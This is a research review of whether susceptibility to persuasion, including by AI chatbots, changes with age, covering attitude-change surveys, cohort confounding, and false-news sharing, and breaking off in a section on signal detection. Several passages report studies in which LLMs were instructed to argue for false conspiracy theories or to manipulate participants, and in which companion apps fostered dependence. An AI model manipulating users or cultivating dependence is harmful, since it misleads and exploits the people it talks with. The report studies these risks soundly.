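# Who is most susceptible to AI persuasion, and does vulnerability track age?

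## What susceptibility means and why age is assumed to matter

Susceptibility to persuasion is how much a person changes a belief, an attitude or a course of action when someone tries to change it. Psychologists have compared it across ages for more than a century, first in schoolchildren and later in adults. The comparison now has a practical use because the large language model (LLM) behind a chatbot, an AI system that learns from text to write and converse, can argue with millions of people at once. Most current safeguards restrict what a chatbot may do with users under 18 and place few limits on what it may do with adults. These safeguards cover most of the danger if people become steadily harder to persuade as they mature, but that is less certain than it sounds.

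Persuasion is a change in someone's belief, attitude or action caused by a message or conversation meant to produce it. Researchers measure it in experiments such as the nine that Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues ran for Google DeepMind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a topic on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges about it with an LLM instructed to favour one side, while a control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. All participants then rated their view again and decided whether to back it with a commitment, which in one task involved money.

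The treatment effect in such a trial is the average difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to the persuasive conversation and those randomly assigned to the control. On a 0 to 100 scale, it is measured in percentage points (pp). If the control group reads slanted cards, the effect captures only what conversation adds to one-sided reading. A moderator is a trait that the treatment effect varies with. If age is a moderator, the same conversation has a different average effect on 20-year-olds than on 70-year-olds.

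### Four things in one word

People who call teenagers or pensioners "vulnerable" to AI may mean any of four things. The first is exposure, or how often a person encounters persuasive attempts. The second is susceptibility itself, or how much the person changes in response to an attempt. The third is attachment, the trust and reliance that a person develops toward a chatbot they turn to for company. In extreme cases, attachment becomes emotional dependence, in which the chatbot's absence distresses the user or the chatbot displaces other relationships. The fourth is how much the person loses when persuasion succeeds.

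Exposure and susceptibility are easy to confuse. Political scientists long judged how persuadable people were by asking the same people the same questions years apart. But as Visser and Krosnick (1998) pointed out in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, an opinion can stay the same either because the person resists arguments against it or because they haven't encountered any. Exposure does seem to vary with age. An earlier study by Tyler and Schuller, which the paper reviews, found that younger adults had more of some of the experiences that might change their minds.

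Attachment is different again because it can arise without any attempt to persuade. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence. It also suggests that attachment could increase a system's influence, since people may be swayed more as they grow fonder of it and ask it for more advice.

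The size of the potential loss can outweigh every other factor. Consider two hypothetical people who would each fall for one scam in a hundred. A student who meets fifty scams a year and could lose $100 to each would lose an average of $50 a year. A retired homeowner who meets only ten a year, but could lose $40,000 to each, would lose an average of $4,000. A trial that measured only susceptibility would find no difference between them.

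### When changing one's mind is a fault

A large shift in belief does not by itself show that people are gullible, since they may have given up a false belief after hearing good evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this. In its first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. The theories were overwhelmingly false, so the first group mostly moved towards the truth and the second mostly away from it. Participants would therefore look admirably open to evidence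 if only the first result were known, and gullible if only the second were.

Their later behaviour fits neither description. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the misled group dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. When Costello and colleagues told an ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the upward shift in belief shrank to about 4.6 points, while the downward shift stayed near 11. People seem to have been responding to what looked like facts, which they couldn't check during the conversation.

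*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the weakness. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed some of them with an LLM that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%, but the analysis found no real difference between the two. Participants in the first experiment were undergraduates with an average age of 21.6, adults whom a rule protecting only people under 18 would not cover.

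So responsiveness becomes a weakness when people change their minds regardless of whether the claim is true, or against their own interests. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons the listener can examine, from manipulation, which bypasses the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They count manipulation as a harm in the process even when it fails, and they separately assess harm in the outcome by whether the person changed and whether the change was bad for them. The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw in practice, and Bengio and colleagues call it contentious.

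If a trial uses only true messages and 25-year-olds change their views more than 50-year-olds, the younger group may be better at reasoning. Resistance to persuasion is not always a strength, since someone who never changes their mind also keeps their mistaken beliefs. A fair comparison between ages needs to test every group with both true and false claims.

### The case for a steady decline

This report tests the assumption that susceptibility falls steadily with age and maturity. *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course* (Eaton, Visser and colleagues, 2009) traces this assumption to the proverb about old dogs and new tricks, and notes that social scientists largely shared it until fairly recently.

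Good evidence supports this assumption for young people. *Susceptibility to prosocial and antisocial influence in adolescence* (2020) summarises several studies in which social influence was strongest in late childhood and adolescence and then declined steadily into adulthood. In *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* (2021), about 780 young people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later, learned what someone else preferred, and chose again. Older participants shifted their choices less, and the same individuals also shifted less when they returned about a year and a half later. However, the correlation with age was −0.10, so age accounted for about 1% of the variation between people. Many adults can therefore be easier to influence than many teenagers, even if susceptibility declines on average.

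Supporters of the assumption have three main reasons to expect susceptibility to keep declining, and brain maturation is the one that comes up most readily in discussions of minors. But it doesn't support drawing the line at 18. *Topological turning points across the human lifespan* (2025) finds four turning points in brain-network data, at about 9, 32, 66 and 83. In *Waves of Maturation and Senescence in Micro-structural MRI Markers* (2018), a scan-based marker of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, stays roughly level only between about 37 and 69. If such maturation were what protected people, the line would belong somewhere in the thirties, and concern would rise again from the late sixties. Neither measure tests how easily someone is persuaded, though.

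Experience is a better reason to expect age to matter. In Visser and Krosnick's account, each relevant experience makes an attitude a little more stable, and people settle among friends who share and reinforce their views. But it is an open question how much of what a person learns from forty years of dealing with salesmen carries over to a courteous, tireless machine.

The remaining reason is that opinions become more stable with age. Older people have had longer to connect their views to one another and to commit to them in public. This should protect them most from persuasion on subjects where they already have a view, such as abortion or taxes. It should help much less with an unfamiliar investment or food supplement, about which a 60-year-old may have no more of an opinion than a 20-year-old.

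The popular belief that people become harder to persuade as they age is weak evidence that they do. When Visser and Krosnick asked Americans how likely they were to change their minds, the likelihood they reported fell linearly with age, but measured attitude change did not.

### The rival shapes

A profile is monotone if susceptibility only rises or only falls with age, and non-monotone if it changes direction. Researchers have proposed both kinds, and most of the names below come from Visser and Krosnick.

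| Profile | Course over adult life | Reasoning behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady decline ("increasing persistence") | High in youth, a little lower every year | Experience accumulates and like-minded friends reinforce it |
| High only in youth ("impressionable years") | A sharp drop after early adulthood, then low and flat | Core views form when people first vote, work and deal with institutions |
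| U-shape ("life stages") | High in youth, lowest in midlife, high again in old age | Roles change often at both ends of adult life; late in life social circles shrink and counter-arguing gets harder |
| Rising in old age | Little change until later life, then upwards | The late-life pressures apply, without any special weakness in youth |
| No relation ("perpetual susceptibility") | Flat | Traits other than age decide who changes |

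Researchers disagree most about whether susceptibility rises again in old age. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) analysed American election surveys, conducted between 1956 and 1980, that interviewed the same voters more than once. They concluded that susceptibility is high in late adolescence and early adulthood, drops steeply and then stays low. Answers did become less consistent among people aged 66 to 83, but they attributed this to random error rather than changes of mind. Nine years later, Krosnick and Visser used experiments and concluded that susceptibility follows a U-shaped curve, rising again in old age. Eaton and colleagues report that several large, representative samples have since shown the same curve.

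*Older adults are relatively more susceptible to impulsive social influence* (2024) also points to a rise in susceptibility late in life, at least to influence that pushes people towards taking a reward immediately. But it compares only two groups, older and young adults, so it can't show whether susceptibility rises steadily from 20 to 80 or falls in middle age and then rises above its starting level.

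These shapes have very different consequences for a cutoff at 18. If the impressionable-years account is right, some of the most persuadable people are between 18 and 25, just above the cutoff. The depth of the curve matters as well as its shape, since a U can be so shallow that age makes little difference. The four parts of vulnerability also need not change with age in the same way. Exposure could fall with age while susceptibility stays flat and the possible loss rises.

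### Age, generation and year

Suppose a trial in 2026 finds that 75-year-olds change their views more than 45-year-olds after talking to a chatbot. The difference could come from ageing itself or from being new to chatbots late in life, since these 75-year-olds were born around 1951 and had passed 70 before ChatGPT appeared. People who turn 75 in 2066 will have had such systems around them since their early thirties, and may respond quite differently.

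Three things are in play. An age effect comes from growing older. A cohort effect comes from when someone was born, and a period effect comes from the year of measurement and touches everyone alive in it. An identity ties them together:

age = year − birth year

Random assignment doesn't get around this, because age itself can't be randomly assigned. Randomizing who talks to the chatbot can still give a sound estimate of the treatment effect at each age.

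*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) shows exactly how age and cohort effects are confounded. Suppose, for simplicity, that the outcome changes linearly, by α with each year of age, π with each calendar year and γ with each later year of birth. The outcome is then α × age + π × year + γ × birth year, plus a constant. Because birth year is year minus age, this equals (α − γ) × age + (π + γ) × year, plus the same constant. In a single survey the year is the same for everyone, so the slope across ages is α − γ, the age effect minus the cohort effect, and the data cannot separate the two.

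The survey could show an age gap even if ageing had no effect (α = 0). For example, if each later birth year reduced the shift by 0.1 pp because later generations know chatbots better (γ = −0.1), the survey would show susceptibility rising by 0.1 pp with every year of age, and people of 75 would appear 5 pp more persuadable than people of 25.

Following the same people over time removes the differences between generations, but the measured slope then combines the effects of age and period (α + π). Someone who took part in a chatbot trial in 2026 and returns in 2031 will be five years older and will face a newer model.

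Repeated surveys of many generations do better, but Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, explains that although they can reveal curves, they cannot divide straight-line trends among age, period and cohort. The data would look the same whether each added one unit a year or period added two and the others nothing. This matters for deciding whether susceptibility declines steadily with age or follows a U. Repeated surveys could show that the age profile bends upwards, but the unknown straight-line trend tilts the whole curve, which moves the lowest point of a U. With enough tilt, that point falls beyond the end of life, leaving a decline that slows down but never reverses.

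Age groups also differ in their make-up. Visser and Krosnick note that 18% of Americans aged 18 to 24 had completed at least a year of college in 1952, compared with 45% in 1993. They also note that women, who live longer, are over-represented among the very old. They adjusted for education, sex and race, but conceded that a difference between generations could still explain their results.

Statistics alone can't solve this problem, and Bell advises researchers to state their assumptions and defend them from theory. Fosse and Winship recommend measuring the suspected cause directly where possible. For chatbots, that means recording how much each participant has used them and comparing 75-year-olds who use them daily with 75-year-olds who never have, although people who take up a new technology at that age are hardly typical. The limited evidence available gives little support to the idea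 that people are easier to mislead because AI is new to them. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people who knew AI well or used it often were just as likely to be deceived. A 75-year-old who is easy to mislead now needs the same protection whatever the reason. But the reason matters for a rule meant to last, because a cohort effect stays with the same people as they age, while a fixed age limit will also cover later generations who may not share it.

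## How understanding and firmness of opinion change over adult life

The effect of age on persuasion is hard to guess because people are unlikely to be persuaded by an argument they don't understand, but those who understand it easily may also be quick to see its flaws. A 16-year-old may give up an opinion more readily than a 45-year-old, yet be more likely to fail to follow a long argument against it. In *Personality and susceptibility to social influence* (1968), the psychologist William McGuire combined understanding an argument and yielding to it in one formula. We can use it to work out how the same people's susceptibility could fall, rise or change direction with age, depending on the message.

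### Taking a message in and yielding to it

McGuire's word for attending to a message and understanding it is reception. Yielding is accepting what one has understood. A person has to do both, so the chances multiply:

chance of change = chance of reception × chance of yielding

The chance of yielding is the chance that someone who has already taken in the message will accept it. The table uses invented figures to show how the formula behaves.

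| Age | Yielding | Reception, ordinary message | Change, ordinary message | Reception, patient chatbot | Change, patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| 78 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.405 |

With the ordinary message, the chance of being persuaded follows a shallow U across age. The teenager is twice as likely as the 45-year-old to yield but a third less likely to take the message in, and the two differences largely cancel. Suppose a chatbot rephrases anything the listener finds hard and waits as long as they like, so that reception reaches 0.9 at every age while the likelihood of yielding stays the same. The 45-year-old's chance of being persuaded doesn't change, because their reception was already 0.9, but the gap between the teenager and the 45-year-old triples, from 7.5 points to 22.5.

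A harder message has the opposite effect. If a dense policy document cuts reception to 0.3 at ages 16 and 78 but leaves it at 0.9 at 45, the chances of change are 0.15 at 16, 0.225 at 45 and 0.135 at 78, which makes the middle-aged adult the easiest to persuade. So an age profile measured with newspaper editorials may not apply to conversation, even if people's willingness to yield is the same in both.

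The formula does not account for cases where people change their minds without taking an argument in, because the speaker sounds expert or offers a lot of reasons. It can also fit almost any age profile if researchers choose both probabilities after seeing the data. A proper test would measure reception separately, for instance by asking people what the message said.

In *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled earlier experiments to test the formula on these two traits. Both should help people take in a message but make them less willing to yield, so people with moderate levels of either trait should be the easiest to influence. As expected, people with moderate self-esteem changed more than those with low self-esteem, who tend to be distracted and withdrawn, and more than those with high self-esteem, who tend to trust their own view.

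Less intelligent people were easier to influence, whereas McGuire's formula predicted a peak at middling intelligence. The formula could still hold if most of the messages were easy, because nearly everyone would have understood them and only differences in yielding would have remained. Visser and Krosnick, who cite the meta-analysis, describe the result as applying to messages that are easy to comprehend and reach everyone equally. That reading is reasonable, and it fits the patient chatbot in the table fairly well. But it reconciles the formula with the result only after the fact, and neither trait is a stand-in for age.

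### What ageing does to each step

Psychologists commonly divide mental abilities into fluid ones, which people use to work through something new, and crystallised ones, which draw on what they already know. Fluid abilities include speed and working memory, the capacity to hold a few things in mind while using them. Scores on cognitive tests start to fall at around 20 and fall faster after about 50, according to research that Visser and Krosnick summarise. Vocabulary and general knowledge, however, typically grow through midlife and hold up into the sixties or beyond.

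A 16-year-old and a 78-year-old could therefore both have the reception of 0.6 in the example, for different reasons. The teenager thinks quickly but may not know what a bond yield is, while the pensioner may know but lose track when someone talks fast or builds a case out of six linked claims. A chatbot can help with both problems by explaining the term to the teenager and slowing down for the pensioner.

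How age affects yielding to an argument is harder to predict. To resist an argument, people have to find a reply, and older adults know more but take longer to recall what they need. A written conversation should make this easier because they can go at their own pace, but a chatbot that answers every objection makes them keep coming up with new ones.

In nearly all the adult research, resistance to persuasion rises between ages 20 and 45, even though mental speed and working memory decline from the early twenties. Mental decline therefore can't explain the whole adult pattern, and something else must make opinions firmer over those years by enough to outweigh it.

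### Following the same opinions for years

In interviews repeated over the years, error can look like a change of mind. A low correlation between people's answers in 1956 and 1958 may mean that their opinions changed, or that they answered carelessly or misheard the question. Three interviews with each person are enough to distinguish error from real change, at least in the simplest case.

Call the reliability of the answers ρ, meaning the share of the variation in them that reflects real differences of opinion, and assume it is the same at each interview. Let s₁₂ be the true stability of opinion between the first interview and the second, and s₂₃ the stability between the second and the third. The three observed correlations are then:

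r₁₂ = ρ × s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ × s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ × s₁₂ × s₂₃

Careless answers lower all three correlations by the same factor, ρ, while real changes accumulate. Dividing the last equation by the one above it cancels ρ and gives s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃.

In a hypothetical survey with three interviews, answers at neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.60 among both old and young people. If the first and last interviews correlate at 0.58 among the old, their true stability is 0.97 and their reliability only 0.62, which means they hold steady opinions but report them erratically. If that correlation is 0.45 among the young, their stability is 0.75 and their reliability 0.80, which means they report their opinions accurately but their opinions are changing. A researcher with only two interviews could not detect this difference.

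Krosnick and Alwin used estimates of roughly this kind and found the impressionable-years pattern, with no late rise in changeability. Visser and Krosnick list other studies that corrected for error and mostly agreed, with stability lowest between 18 and 25. They also note that the election surveys behind much of this work left out people living in dormitories or serving in the military, most of whom are young. If students and soldiers hold firmer views than others their age, perhaps because of their education or close circles of friends, the surveys overstated how changeable young people's opinions are.

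Attitudes can stay stable because people resist change or because they encounter little that might change them, and even an error-free estimate of stability can't separate the two. In *Aging and Attitude Change* (1991), Tyler and Schuller therefore asked people about experiences that might have changed their attitudes. Taken alone, their stability estimates were consistent with attitudes changing steadily less with age. But the oldest respondents showed the strongest link between how good or bad an experience had been and what they thought afterwards. Tyler and Schuller concluded that people remain open to change throughout life, and that older people just have fewer experiences that might change their attitudes.

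Visser and Krosnick raised a good objection. Someone who already distrusts an organisation may behave in a way that makes an encounter with it go badly, or may remember an ordinary encounter as a bad one. Either would create a correlation between experience and attitude even if the experience changed no one's mind. If older people do this more than younger people, they will seem more open to changing their minds than they are.

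### Putting the same challenge to every age

A fairer comparison is to try to persuade people of all ages in the same way and count who changes their mind. Visser and Krosnick did this by telephone because it let them reach representative samples of adults, who would have been very hard to bring into a laboratory.

In the spring of 1996, interviewers asked 1,511 American adults whether the US military should push back a hypothetical invasion of one country by another. In a follow-up question, 46% said they would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite of their answer. In a 1986 survey, 1,113 adults around San Francisco gave their views on four policies about race and heard a short objection to each view. Supporters of preferential college admission for black students, for example, heard that it could mean fewer opportunities for qualified white students. After hearing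 the objections, 73% gave up at least one of their four positions.

Some of the people who changed their answers may just have been agreeing with the interviewer. In the San Francisco survey, respondents who said they cared more about being accepted by others changed more often, but the age pattern remained after the analysis took this into account. For a stricter check, interviewers asked 505 adults in Ohio whether global warming would be good, bad or neither. A random half answered before working through questions about possible consequences, and the other half answered afterwards. Working through the questions raised the share who said "bad" by 16 percentage points, though nobody had argued for any view.

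Eaton and colleagues later used a fuller message, an essay against the death penalty. They asked a nationally representative online sample of 1,738 Americans to rate their view of the death penalty on a seven-point scale, showed the essay to the 1,449 who were neutral or in favour, and immediately asked them again.

All four analyses fitted a curve using age and age squared, and all four curves were U-shaped. The published coefficients give the approximate depth of each curve.

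| Source | Challenge | Age at lowest point | Fall from 18 to lowest point | Rise from lowest point to 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visser and Krosnick | United Nations disagrees | 60 | 15 points | 2 points |
| Visser and Krosnick | Objection on racial policy | 50 | 13 points | 12 points |
| Visser and Krosnick | Thinking about global warming | 50 | 34 points | 25 points |
| Eaton and colleagues | Essay against the death penalty | 50 | 4 points | 4 points |

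The meaning of a point depends on the question. For the United Nations and racial-policy questions, it is one in every hundred respondents saying they would change. For global warming, it is a one-percentage-point difference in how much the exercise raised the share who answered "bad". For the death penalty, it is one point on the attitude scale, rescaled to 0–100. The dramatic-looking global warming figures come from the smallest sample and are the least precise.

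Visser and Krosnick pooled their three surveys and estimated a linear age effect of d = 0.15 and a curved one of d = 0.12, both below the 0.2 conventionally considered small. People with the warmest view of the United Nations were 49 percentage points more likely to change their minds than people with the coldest view. Trust in the United Nations would therefore predict who follows its advice much better than age would.

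The telephone challenges were so short that almost everyone must have understood them. In McGuire's terms, the curves should therefore be close to pure yielding curves, like the chatbot column of the invented example, but they are much shallower than that column.

The death-penalty result is harder to interpret because everyone in the analysis read the essay, so there was no control group. Eaton and colleagues had also selected people whose first answer was neutral or favourable. Some of them will have scored a little high by chance and would have scored lower the second time even without the essay. This drop is largest where answers are most erratic, and Krosnick and Alwin found answers more erratic among people over 65, so it could account for part of the late rise.

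The curve showed up clearly only among men, whose lowest point was about 8 points below their level at 18. Women's results showed no reliable relation with age. This difference between the sexes is tentative because the direct test for it fell short of the usual threshold for significance, and Eaton and colleagues say it may be a quirk of the sample or the topic.

### Why opinions might be firmest in midlife

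If people resist persuasion more in midlife, their opinions should differ in some way at that age. Visser and Krosnick looked at three likely causes of attitude strength, which is how firmly someone holds an opinion: how important the issue is to them, how certain they feel, and how much they think they know about it.

The findings come from three face-to-face national surveys of Americans. One 1984 survey covered six issues, including gun control and the death penalty, and had 1,473 respondents. Another that year covered four other issues, including guaranteed jobs, and had 2,257. A 1996 survey covered five issues and had 1,714. In all three, the importance people attached to the issues rose through early adulthood, peaked between about 45 and 50, and began to drop after about 65. How much people thought they knew, measured only in the survey on six issues, peaked at around 55. How certain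 they were of their opinions, measured only in 1996, rose less in early adulthood and began to fall sooner.

The bends are again reliable but small. Adding one to each equation raised the share of variation explained from 6.9% to 7.4% for perceived knowledge and from 2.1% to 3.0% for certainty.

These qualities also don't form a single trait of firmness. Importance and perceived knowledge correlated at only 0.17. Women rated the issues as more important than men did, while men rated their own knowledge of them higher. More educated people felt much better informed, but education was unrelated to certainty. Someone might care less about an issue at 70 than at 50 and be just as sure about it, and it isn't obvious whether they would be easier to persuade.

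The main weakness is that Visser and Krosnick measured attitude change in some samples and importance, certainty and knowledge in others, so they could show only that the curves run in parallel. They called for surveys that measure everything in the same people. One check they could make showed that something can become more common with age without being related to attitude change. Losing a partner or friends might plausibly leave older people with less support for their views, and the share of San Francisco respondents who lived alone rose from about 30% in midlife to about 50% at 75 and over. But living alone had no relation to whether people changed their minds, even among those over 50.

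Eaton and colleagues proposed another cause: people in midlife are more often in charge. Among 912 working adults in a 1991 survey, authority over other employees rose with age until about 50 and then declined. The share of adults in managers' jobs followed the same pattern in a Census Bureau survey of 809,627 adults. Others expect a boss to be resolute, and those in charge may come to value resoluteness in themselves. In interviews with 553 residents of California, Illinois and Georgia, people in midlife were also the most likely to say it is better to hold definite opinions than to stay neutral on most issues.

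Eaton and colleagues tested whether power causes that preference by giving 49 students a vocabulary exercise. Of the students whose word list included terms like "boss" and "dominate", 62.5% preferred definite opinions, compared with 24% of the rest. This result deserves little weight because the sample is small, and experiments that try to shift attitudes by exposing people to a few words have often failed when others repeated them.

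The death-penalty survey offers somewhat better evidence. Men who spent most of their working time supervising others changed their views less after reading the essay, and adjusting for this slightly flattened the age curve among men. Power at work also peaked in midlife among women, but it did not reliably predict how much their views changed. Even among men, it accounted for only part of the curve, and the survey can't rule out that stubborn people are more likely to be promoted.

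Older people may also have good reason to become easier to persuade, because the world has changed. Visser and Krosnick point out that an opinion formed at 25 may no longer fit the world at 75. In the 1950s, for example, "welfare" referred to different programmes, serving different people, than it does today. An older person who changes their mind about it after hearing a good argument may just be responding to those changes.

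Henry and Sears (2009), in *The Crystallization of Contemporary Racial Prejudice across the Lifespan*, examined the age at which opinions about race settle. They studied what they call symbolic racism, roughly the belief that discrimination has dwindled and that black Americans' disadvantages are now their own fault. Their data came from white respondents to American election surveys, 1,224 from the early 1990s and 861 from 2000. They focused on how well-formed the attitude was more than on how prejudiced people were. To measure this, they looked at whether someone's four answers agreed with one another, whether the answers were similar two years later, and how closely they matched the person's views on related policies.

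Agreement among the four answers peaked at age 39 in both sets of surveys, and the match with views on race policy peaked at 43 and 42. If a cohort effect alone explained those peaks, they should have moved up by several years between the surveys. Other measures were less consistent. The link with general conservatism followed a curve across age in the 1990s but was flat in 2000. The link with negative feelings towards black people weakened steadily with age in the earlier surveys but didn't vary with age in the later one.

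This is useful evidence that a complex political attitude is best organised in middle age, but nobody tried to change the attitude, so we don't know whether it is also hardest to change then. People whose answers are loosely connected may be easier to persuade, or their answers may just be noisier. Age also explained only about 2% of the differences between people in how consistent their answers were.

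One large set of questionnaires instead suggests that open-mindedness declines steadily with age. *Age Differences in Open-Mindedness* pools 12 studies in which 9,010 participants aged 18 to 87 completed two scales of actively open-minded thinking, the readiness to weigh evidence against one's own view. Scores fell slightly with age (correlations of −0.11 and −0.13), so age accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation. People's descriptions of their own thinking may not match what they do when someone argues with them. Visser and Krosnick found that more educated respondents considered themselves more likely to change their minds than less educated respondents did, but changed less in the experiments.

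### Is it really a U?

The claim that susceptibility rises again in old age rests mostly on the squared term in those regressions, which is a poor test of it. A regression on age and age squared fits a parabola, which is symmetric and has no level stretch. If susceptibility actually drops through the twenties and then stays level for life, the fitted curve will still bottom out and climb again, so the squared term may well be significant even though nothing in the data rises.

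Visser and Krosnick's own figures show how easily this can happen. When they split the United Nations sample into age groups and adjusted for education, sex and race, the shares who would change their minds were:

| Age group | Would change their minds |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 57% |
| 26–35 | 49% |
| 36–50 | 44% |
| 51–65 | 45% |
| 66–97 | 43% |

The oldest group is the most resistant. Yet a parabola fitted to these five numbers reaches its lowest point at about age 61 and rises by more than 6 points by age 89. The fit uses 74 as the oldest group's age, because most of its members were probably nearer 66 than 97. The published curve also has its lowest point at about 60. The same data are therefore compatible with both the fitted U and a curve that falls in youth and then stays level.

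Visser and Krosnick noticed the discrepancy, which also appeared in their other two surveys, and attributed it to how the ages were grouped. They argued that the very old are few, so people in their late sixties far outnumber them in any group that starts at 66. That may be true, but it also means that the whole upturn depends on a small number of people in their late seventies and eighties. In the United Nations survey, the squared term was only marginally significant (p < 0.10), even on a one-tailed test, which is easier to pass because it counts only evidence in the expected direction.

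Uri Simonsohn offered a better test in *Two Lines* (2018). The researcher picks a dividing age and fits one straight line to the people below it and another to those above it, instead of fitting a parabola to everyone. To count as a U, the line for younger people has to slope down, the line for older people has to slope up, and each slope has to be statistically significant on its own. Simonsohn also supplied a procedure for choosing the dividing age that gives the test more power to detect a U.

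The United Nations survey would almost certainly pass the test on the younger side and fail it on the older side. If 200 of its respondents were over 65 and about half of them changed their minds, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between the younger and older halves of that group. The fitted curve rises by only 2 points between ages 70 and 80. The San Francisco and Ohio surveys have larger fitted rises but fewer respondents, and their results by age group show no upturn either.

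Of the four surveys, the death-penalty survey gives the best hint of a real rise in susceptibility later in life. A straight line fitted across all ages was flat. If susceptibility had dropped after youth and stayed low, the line should have sloped downwards, so something later in life must have offset the drop. But this is also the survey in which erratic answers could be mistaken for persuasion, and the women in it showed no clear curve.

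For one measure, the consistency of people's answers about race, Henry and Sears also drew a smoothed curve, which follows the data without assuming a parabola. The curve stayed level into the fifties and then fell, which is decent evidence that attitudes become less coherent late in adult life. The two-year stability of the same attitude is closer to susceptibility, but the evidence for it is thin. Stability peaked at 40, but the margin of error extended to 73, so it is unclear when the decline begins.

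Later panels, which interview the same people several times, also show more change among the young but offer little support for a rebound later in life. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), examined 183 attitudes and behaviours in American surveys from 2006 to 2014 that interviewed people three times. Most of the change they found was temporary or came from errors in the answers, and people tended to return to their earlier positions. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young. Like every panel, these surveys did not measure what people were exposed to.

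Settling this would require putting the same challenge to far more old people than any of these surveys reached. If about half of each group changes its mind, a researcher would need roughly 1,600 people aged 66 to 75 and another 1,600 over 75 to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between the groups. The largest of Visser and Krosnick's telephone experiments had 1,511 respondents of all ages.

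## Age and the judging and sharing of false news

There is little evidence that people become easier to persuade again in old age, though many assume it because of how older people behave online. Older Americans shared more false news than younger ones during the 2016 presidential election, but when researchers show people headlines and ask which are true, older adults usually do at least as well as younger ones. People can share a story without believing it, so the higher rate of sharing does not by itself show that older people are easier to fool.

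### Who shared false news

The best-known figure is that people over 65 shared seven times as much fake news as the youngest adults. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019) reported it in *Less than you think*. They surveyed 3,500 Americans and asked for access to their Facebook profiles. They then matched 1,191 people's answers to their posts and counted the links to known fake-news websites.

Only 101 of those people, or 8.5%, had shared even one such article. The over-65s shared an average of 0.75 articles each, compared with 0.26 for people aged 45 to 65. The factor of seven comes from a statistical model that holds ideology, education and the total number of links shared constant. Its estimate for the over-65s is 1.9 on a natural-log scale, which is a ratio of about 6.7. But the standard error is 0.75, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 29 times. With a different list of fake-news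 sites, the ratio was between three and four.

So older people very probably did share more false news, but "seven times" is far too precise. Guess and colleagues also couldn't see anyone's news feed, so they couldn't tell whether older users were more likely to share the false stories they saw or just saw more of them.

*Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to voter registration records, then sampled posts from the accounts each person followed to estimate what that person might have seen. Age was one of the two strongest predictors of how much of the political news in someone's feed came from fake-news sources. But it was only weakly related to whether they shared news from those sources, once the analysis accounted for exposure and political activity. Whether people shared a political story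 they came across depended most on whether it suited their politics.

Grinberg and colleagues left the most extreme accounts out of those comparisons, with good reason. About 16 accounts, or 0.1% of the panel, made 79.8% of all the shares from fake-news sources, and many of the heaviest sharers were probably partly automated. *Aging in an "Infodemic"* (Pehlivanoglu, Lighthall and colleagues, 2022) attributes to the same panel the often-repeated figure that users over 50 shared 80% of the fake news on Twitter. A few extremely active accounts could produce that figure regardless of what other users over 50 shared.

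### Telling true from false

Counting how many false headlines people believe isn't a good test of judgement, because someone who distrusts everything would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, avoids this problem by measuring discernment and response bias separately. Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to call claims true, or to call them false, regardless of whether they are.

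Both measures start from the share of true headlines that a person calls true and the share of false headlines that they call true. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 25% becomes −0.67. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the two positions:

d′ = z(true headlines called true) − z(false headlines called true)

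Response bias, written c, is minus the average of the two positions. It is positive for someone who leans towards "false" and negative for someone who leans towards "true". Here are three invented readers:

| Reader | True headlines called true | False headlines called true | Discernment (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Ben | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
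| Cleo | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |

Ana is a better judge than Ben because she accepts as many true headlines and fewer false ones. Cleo believes half as many false headlines as Ben, and she would beat even Ana on a test made up entirely of false headlines. But Cleo scores well on false headlines because she is suspicious of every headline, and her discernment is the same as Ben's.

When most news is true, suspicious readers reject many true stories for each false one. In the average feed that Grinberg and colleagues studied, about 1.2% of political links led to fake-news sources. Suppose 12 stories in every 1,000 are false. Cleo would reject about 10 false stories and 395 true ones, while Ben would reject about 7 false stories and 198 true ones. Experiments usually use equal numbers of true and false headlines, which makes Cleo's suspicion look much more sensible than it would be in everyday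 life.

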